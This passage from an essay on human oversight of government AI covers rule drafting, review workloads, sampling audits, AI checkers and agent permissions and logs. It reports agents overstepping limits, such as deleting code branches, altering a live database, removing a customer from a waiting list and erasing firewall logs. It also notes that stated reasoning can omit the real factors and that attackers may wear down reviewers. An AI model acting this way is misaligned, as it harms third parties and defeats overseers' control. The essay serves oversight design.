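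An official can save time and still weigh the options herself if AI finds the sources and calculates the costs and she checks both. She then spends 39 hours instead of 70. The main remaining danger is missing evidence, and an expert can help with that. Rudge recognised a false reference immediately, but he would have needed far longer to write the report himself. Someone who knows a subject well enough to judge a paper can therefore still save time by having AI draft it, which weakens the claim that the AI would be redundant.

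An official who doesn't know the subject is in a worse position, and the AI's explanations may not help her. Users of the transport ministry's tool liked being able to read its explanation for each theme it chose. But Relins and Birks cite research in which models' stated reasoning often left out the factors that had determined their answers.

Relins and Birks recommend that police forces stop using general-purpose AI operationally until researchers can show how it behaves in particular policing tasks. That is defensible for decisions about arrests, but it would be excessive for a policy paper whose author checks the facts and weighs the considerations herself.

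### Drafting rules

In December 2025, the US Transportation Department showed more than 100 employees how to draft regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. ProPublica reported the plan the following month, based on internal records and interviews with six staff members. The presenter reportedly said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. One employee understood that staff would be left to "proofread this machine product". In the demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but, one employee recalled, lacked the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

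A proofreader would notice that, but she would be much less likely to notice that a draft had failed to consider a reasonable alternative. The same department lost the *State Farm* case because of such a failure. She would need to know about the alternative to notice that it was missing, and a polished document gives her no reason to look for it.

The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and a rule should be ready for White House review within 30 days. The time saved on drafting could leave several weeks for more thorough review. But according to meeting notes, he also said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone", which suggests he wanted more rules.

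Suppose a team has 600 hours a month, and each rule takes 200 hours to draft and 100 to check. The team can complete two rules a month. If AI cuts drafting to 20 hours, the team can complete five and still spend 100 hours checking each one. If managers demand ten, only 40 hours are left to check each rule. The department also has fewer people to do the checking, since it has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers.

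Other people review a rule after its drafters do. The White House examines significant proposals, the public comments on them, and courts can strike them down. These checks make AI drafting less dangerous than an automated refusal that takes effect the same day. They would be weaker if the agency also relied on AI to summarise the comments, because the summary could leave out an objection that the drafting model had also missed, and agency staff might never read it.

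According to ProPublica, the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law, told ProPublica that agencies should try these tools, but "with a lot of skepticism".

### Recommending an option

AI has the most influence when it recommends the policy itself. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported on a leaked Department of Government Efficiency presentation about a tool that would help eliminate half of all federal regulations. The tool would identify rules that the law no longer required and draft the repeal documents for lawyers to edit. According to the presentation, the housing department had used it to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. An employee there told the Post that the tool had misread the law in several places.

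Reviewing 1,083 sections at one hour each would occupy about 14 lawyers full-time for two weeks. An hour might be enough to check whether a statute requires a particular rule, but not to find out whether the rule prevents accidents or fraud. The law may also permit a useful rule without requiring it. The tool's designers had already made much of the policy choice by asking only what the law requires.

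Repealing a rule also requires reasons, since *State Farm* concerned a repeal. An official who wants to give her own reasons should write down the options and her provisional choice before she sees the AI's recommendation, just as a caseworker can judge a claim before seeing one. If the recommendation then changes her mind, she should be able to name the fact or argument that persuaded her and find that fact in the original evidence.

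### Nuclear weapons

Governments have specifically promised human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US defence authorisation act for 2025 states that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Their statement was political and did not provide for inspections or define control.

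Neither text stops AI from analysing the warnings a president would rely on. He might have only minutes to decide, and if an AI system wrongly reported an attack, he could keep full control of the decision and still make it on false information.

A reviewer needs relevant knowledge that does not come from the system under review. A Soviet false alarm in September 1983 shows why, although it did not involve AI. A satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more. He was right, and the system had apparently registered reflected sunlight as launches. Human control of nuclear decisions therefore has to include independent sources of warning, and people with the knowledge and authority to doubt them.

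### What records must an agency keep?

An outsider can judge whether an official formed her own view only if the agency keeps evidence of how she used AI. The US National Archives leaves much of this record-keeping to each agency in its guidance of 21 August (Government Executive, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, 2026).

Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt or output is a record depends partly on whether staff relied on it for a decision, circulated it or put it into an agency system. Prompts and outputs are likely to be records if the agency saves them in its own system and uses them for official business. Research that an employee never uses or shares probably isn't a record,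 and neither is a log she keeps only to refresh her memory.

An AI summary that persuades an official to adopt the wages rule should count, since she relied on it. But if she reads it in a chatbot window and nobody saves it, the agency may have nothing to show a court or an inspector general. The National Archives notes that an agency has not necessarily "received" material that exists only on a supplier's platform.

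An agency can destroy an "intermediary" record, one it used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. It might classify the comment summary this way and delete it once the final rule is ready. The guidance covers only the Federal Records Act, so other duties, such as preserving evidence for a lawsuit, could still require the agency to keep it.

The US Army's stricter policy, *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025), requires those responsible for Army systems to keep all user interactions, including prompts and AI-generated content, as official records. This is simpler to apply, but it also preserves many trivial interactions, such as requests to shorten an email.

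For a proposed rule, an agency could keep much less and still show how it used AI. It would need to keep the prompts, the name and version of the model, the comments it processed, the summary or draft it produced, and the changes people made. It should also record which original comments an official read. If the final wages rule did not address late holiday pay, this record would show whether an official had read any of the 250 comments about it.

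## What can an agency do when it has too few people to check every output?

An official who must read 600 public comments before she signs a rule may need several free days. The US federal workforce shrank by nearly 265,000 people between January 2025 and March 2026, according to FedScoop's *Nuclear agency’s top IT official says AI gains will lead to workforce cuts*. An agency that can't check every output has to decide which ones a person will see and how to protect the people affected by the rest.

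### The dispute among officials

Ankur Saini is chief product and technology officer for several units of the Transportation Department. In May 2026 he told a conference that for "transformative" uses of AI he saw no "option but for the human to get out of the loop", as FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* reports. One of his units, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), regulates trucking and bus companies and handles about 500,000 inspections a year. It believes many fraudulent companies escape these inspections. Saini wants AI agents to take over low-risk tasks, such as asking a company for documents.

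Rudolf Rojas, an Agriculture Department official, called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" in October 2026. Will reports that Rojas would let AI agents run without a person only if they had "minimal privileges, minimal role" and the agency had analysed its networks and managed its risks well.

Other officials want people to stay involved. Melody Bell of the Energy Department said her agency would "never take the human being out of the equation". Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, compared using AI to giving a child a gun, because the person who hands it over is still responsible for the consequences.

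These officials disagree less than they seem to. Bell was talking about removing people altogether, while Saini proposed letting software make only "benign decisions". She could, without contradicting herself, let software request a document and have people make every decision that followed.

Deciding which actions are benign is harder. Michigan's MiDAS system also began by asking people for information, and it issued fraud findings against people who didn't return its questionnaire. If the FMCSA's software asked a company for its insurance papers and suspended the company after two weeks of silence, the request would be the first step in a penalty.

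### What it would cost to check everything

If a person spent ten minutes reviewing the AI's work on each of the FMCSA's 500,000 inspections, the reviews would take about 83,000 hours a year, or 52 full-time staff at 1,600 hours each. At an assumed $60 an hour for pay and benefits, they would cost $5 million.

The expense would be noticeable for the FMCSA, which is a small part of its department. But 52 people are about one in a thousand of the department's remaining employees, so the department could review the present number of inspections if it made this a priority. Saini's argument is stronger if AI lets the agency check many more companies, since two million checks a year would need 208 reviewers. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that each review takes ten minutes. Two-minute reviews of the present inspections would need only ten people, and half-hour reviews would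 need 156.

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services receives four to five million health claims a day and has about 500 people working on fraud and other improper payments, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Weekly Roundup* (2026). If those people did nothing but review claims for eight hours, they would have about three seconds for each one. Spending ten minutes on each claim would take at least 80,000 people, more than any government would have hired even without staff cuts.

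An agency that cites a staff shortage should therefore publish this calculation, so that outsiders can see whether it needs 50 more people or 80,000.

The alternatives to checking every output take fewer hours but more skill. Somebody has to design the samples, set the limits and recognise when a tool has gone wrong. Kevin Walsh, who leads technology audits at the Government Accountability Office, said at the same event as Rojas that the government does not have enough oversight or ability to understand what AI is doing. Staff cuts may also remove the few employees who could have run a good audit.

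### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

The simplest way to save reviewers' time is to send them only the cases the tool is uncertain about. This can work better than checking everything. In the earlier example, a tool makes 10,000 recommendations, 500 of them wrong. Reviewers spend five minutes on each, and overturn 40% of the wrong recommendations and 3% of the right ones. Suppose the 1,000 recommendations with the lowest confidence scores contain 300 of the errors.

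| What people review | Hours | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 500 |
| All 10,000 | 833 | 585 |
| The 1,000 least certain | 83 | 401 |

Reviewers do more good with the small set of uncertain outputs because 30% of them are wrong, which leaves fewer correct ones for reviewers to change by mistake. Reviewers might perform somewhat differently on this set, since uncertain cases are often hard for people too.

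The weakness is that nobody checks the cases where the tool was confident, and 200 of those are wrong. Ruth Dale's refusal would probably be one of the 200. The agency should review a random sample of confident cases to find out whether a high score means fewer errors. It also shouldn't let staffing determine the cut-off. If managers send fewer cases for review every time a caseworker leaves, the tool will end up deciding cases it has marked as doubtful.

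### Letting software approve and people refuse

An agency can also let the software approve cases but leave every refusal to a person, so no claimant loses money before someone has looked at her case. This suits benefits, where a wrongful refusal usually does more harm than a wrongful payment. It would be a bad rule for the FMCSA, where the most dangerous mistake is clearing a company whose brakes don't work.

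An agency that uses this arrangement still has to audit its approvals, because few people report mistakes in their own favour.

Claimants may suffer from the wait as well. Suppose the software refers 3,000 claims a month to staff, who can decide 2,500. After a year the backlog is 6,000 claims, more than two months' work, although the software hasn't refused anyone. Staff also know that the software didn't approve the claims they receive, which may incline them to refuse. The agency could mix in some claims that the software would have approved, so that staff can't tell which are which, but that would lengthen the queue.

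### What a clean audit proves

An agency can also let all the outputs through and have an auditor rework a random sample. If the tool's error rate is p, the chance that n random cases contain no errors is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the error rate is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample first falls below 5% at 299 cases, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is about 0.0495. An auditor who reworks 299 random cases and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. At ten minutes per case, this takes her about 50 hours. She needs no more cases for 500,000 inspections than for 50,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, she would need 2,995 cases without an error, which would take about 500 hours.

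The auditor must find no errors. If she finds one, the 299 cases no longer support the claim, and she can't validly restore it by adding cases until the figures improve. To allow for one error, the agency has to plan for 473 cases from the start. The formula also assumes that she recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only 60% of them, finding none in 299 cases supports only the claim that the error rate is below about 1.7%.

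Even if the error rate is below 1%, as claimed, 500,000 inspections could still produce nearly 5,000 mistakes, and those mistakes may be concentrated among very few people.

Suppose 5,000 of the FMCSA's cases involve owners whose surnames appear in a different order on their licences and their insurance papers. The tool wrongly flags half of these cases, 2,500, as fraud and makes no other errors, so its overall error rate is only 0.5%. A random sample of 299 cases has a 22% chance of including none of the 2,500. If the sample includes one or two, the auditor may still correctly report that the tool is right more than 99% of the time.

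If she had drawn just five cases from the affected group, she would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one of the errors. But to sample that group, somebody first has to suspect that the order of surnames matters. The agency can take separate samples by region, language and type of document, and use complaints to find groups it hadn't thought of. It may still miss owners who don't complain and whose problem isn't concentrated in any of those categories.

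### Limits on money and access

A limit can reduce the damage from an error that nobody notices. An agency might let its software make payments of up to $500 and require a person to approve anything larger. Small errors can still add up, since 1,000 wrong payments of $499 cost almost half a million dollars, so the agency also needs a limit on the daily total. If the software normally pays out $40,000 a day, the agency could make it stop at $60,000 until someone has looked at the payments.

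Limits on access can fail because two permitted actions may add up to a forbidden one. Suppose a program is allowed to read medical files and to email a contractor. It could disclose a patient's illness without breaking either rule. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. An official reviewing a request to email the contractor can't judge it without knowing what the program read beforehand.

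### A second AI as the checker

An agency could also have a second AI system check the first, since software doesn't get tired. The most striking evidence for this approach is about computer programming and comes from a company with a commercial interest in the results.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers a coding tool that can require its user's approval before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used the tool, and one approval request partway through each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of them. The testers rejected about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

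The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an official handling real records. A dangerous command is also easier to recognise from its text than a wrong benefit decision. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions that went too far, mostly because it misjudged what the user had authorised.

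Using a second system to check the first adds the most protection when the two make different mistakes. If a tool gets 2% of 10,000 claims wrong and a checker catches 89% of errors of every kind, 22 wrong decisions remain. But if both systems read Dale's file without the payslip, both will probably treat her holiday pay as wages. The agency could give the checker access to something the original tool lacked, such as the employer's payroll system. It should also plant known errors to measure how many the checker catches, as it would with a caseworker.

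### Why nobody can approve every step an agent takes

Most of these methods assume a single output to check. An AI agent may search records, write emails and change files before it produces a result, and any of those steps can do harm. The IBM Center reports a survey of more than 200 technology executives, sponsored by the software company ServiceNow, in which 53% of federal agencies were exploring agents or planning pilots. Another 15% were introducing agents or had finished doing so.

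Suppose an office gives an agent 40 tasks a day, each with 60 steps. At 30 seconds a step, it would take 20 hours to approve them all. People faced with so many requests tend to stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent had blanket approval, which some users had given to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. (Some reports involved both problems.)

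*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. On this view, a safeguard that refers about five actions a day to a reviewer may protect an agency better than one that refers 500. But someone has to choose which actions to refer, and people disagree about what is risky. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions, their agreement scored 0.52, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

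Attackers could take advantage of tired reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work by Google DeepMind on possible attacks that would wear people down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

People seem to look more closely at an agent's plan than at its separate steps. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many of the plans because they were poor rather than dangerous, but they were evidently reading them. If the office spent three minutes on each plan and another three on each of two irreversible steps per task, it would need six hours of review a day instead of 20.

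### Permissions, irreversible actions and logs

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) recommends controls of this kind. Six cyber security agencies from five countries published it, including CISA and the National Security Agency from the United States. The guidance is advisory. It says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems.

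Read literally, this advice would bar AI agents from Dale's medical file. But the six agencies also recommend safeguards for high-impact actions, presumably because they expect some organisations to go further than they advise.

Much of the review happens before the agent starts work, when someone decides which files, accounts and systems it may use. The six agencies describe a fictional organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only when it introduces the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The agencies recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires, using credentials that expire when the job ends, and preventing it from changing its own permissions.

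Even AI developers have trouble keeping their own agents within set limits. Anthropic lists cases in which its models deleted remote branches of code after misreading an instruction, and tried to change a live database.

While the agent is working, a person should approve actions that could do serious harm or are hard to reverse. The six agencies' examples include resetting a system, sending data out of a network and deleting critical records. They want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, an agent that wrongly considered a deletion harmless could also decide that it needed no approval.

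The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly saw a large difference between deleting something they could easily restore and making an irreversible change to a system.

An action can be irreversible because of its effect on other people, even when the software could easily undo it. Suppose an agent marks a claim as "documents missing". A caseworker can remove the mark with one click, but if nobody notices and the claim lapses after 30 days, the claimant may lose several months' money. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a real case in which an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user hadn't approved and the assistant couldn't reverse. A list of actions that need approval should therefore include those that take something away from a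 third party.

Australia has set requirements for its own government agencies, not just advice. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole of AI lifecycle* standard requires them to make a person accountable for an AI agent's decisions and to keep someone in or on the loop. An agency that keeps someone on the loop can comply without having a person approve each step.

Somebody has to read the logs after the agent has finished. The six agencies want agents to be unable to alter their own logs, and want a person to approve any request to delete them. In one of their examples, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. In the procurement example, the logs survive but look normal because the attacker acted through the agent's trusted identity. Even a complete log of an agent's actions may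 not show whether anyone authorised them.

Logs are also long and repetitive, as the six agencies acknowledge. The office with 40 tasks a day would produce 2,400 entries. Software could pick out tasks in which the agent opened unusual records or ran into a limit, and a person could read the logs of those tasks and a few others chosen at random. The reviewer should read each log from beginning to end, because steps that look ordinary individually may be harmful in sequence. At 30 seconds a step, reading four logs in full would take two hours.

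The office would then spend eight hours a day reviewing plans, irreversible steps and logs, or 12 minutes per task. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that the cost of oversight can undermine the main reason for using agents, their ability to work on their own. The agent would save the office nothing if a clerk could do the task herself in ten minutes. But if the task would take her two hours, the office could double its review time and still save a lot of time.
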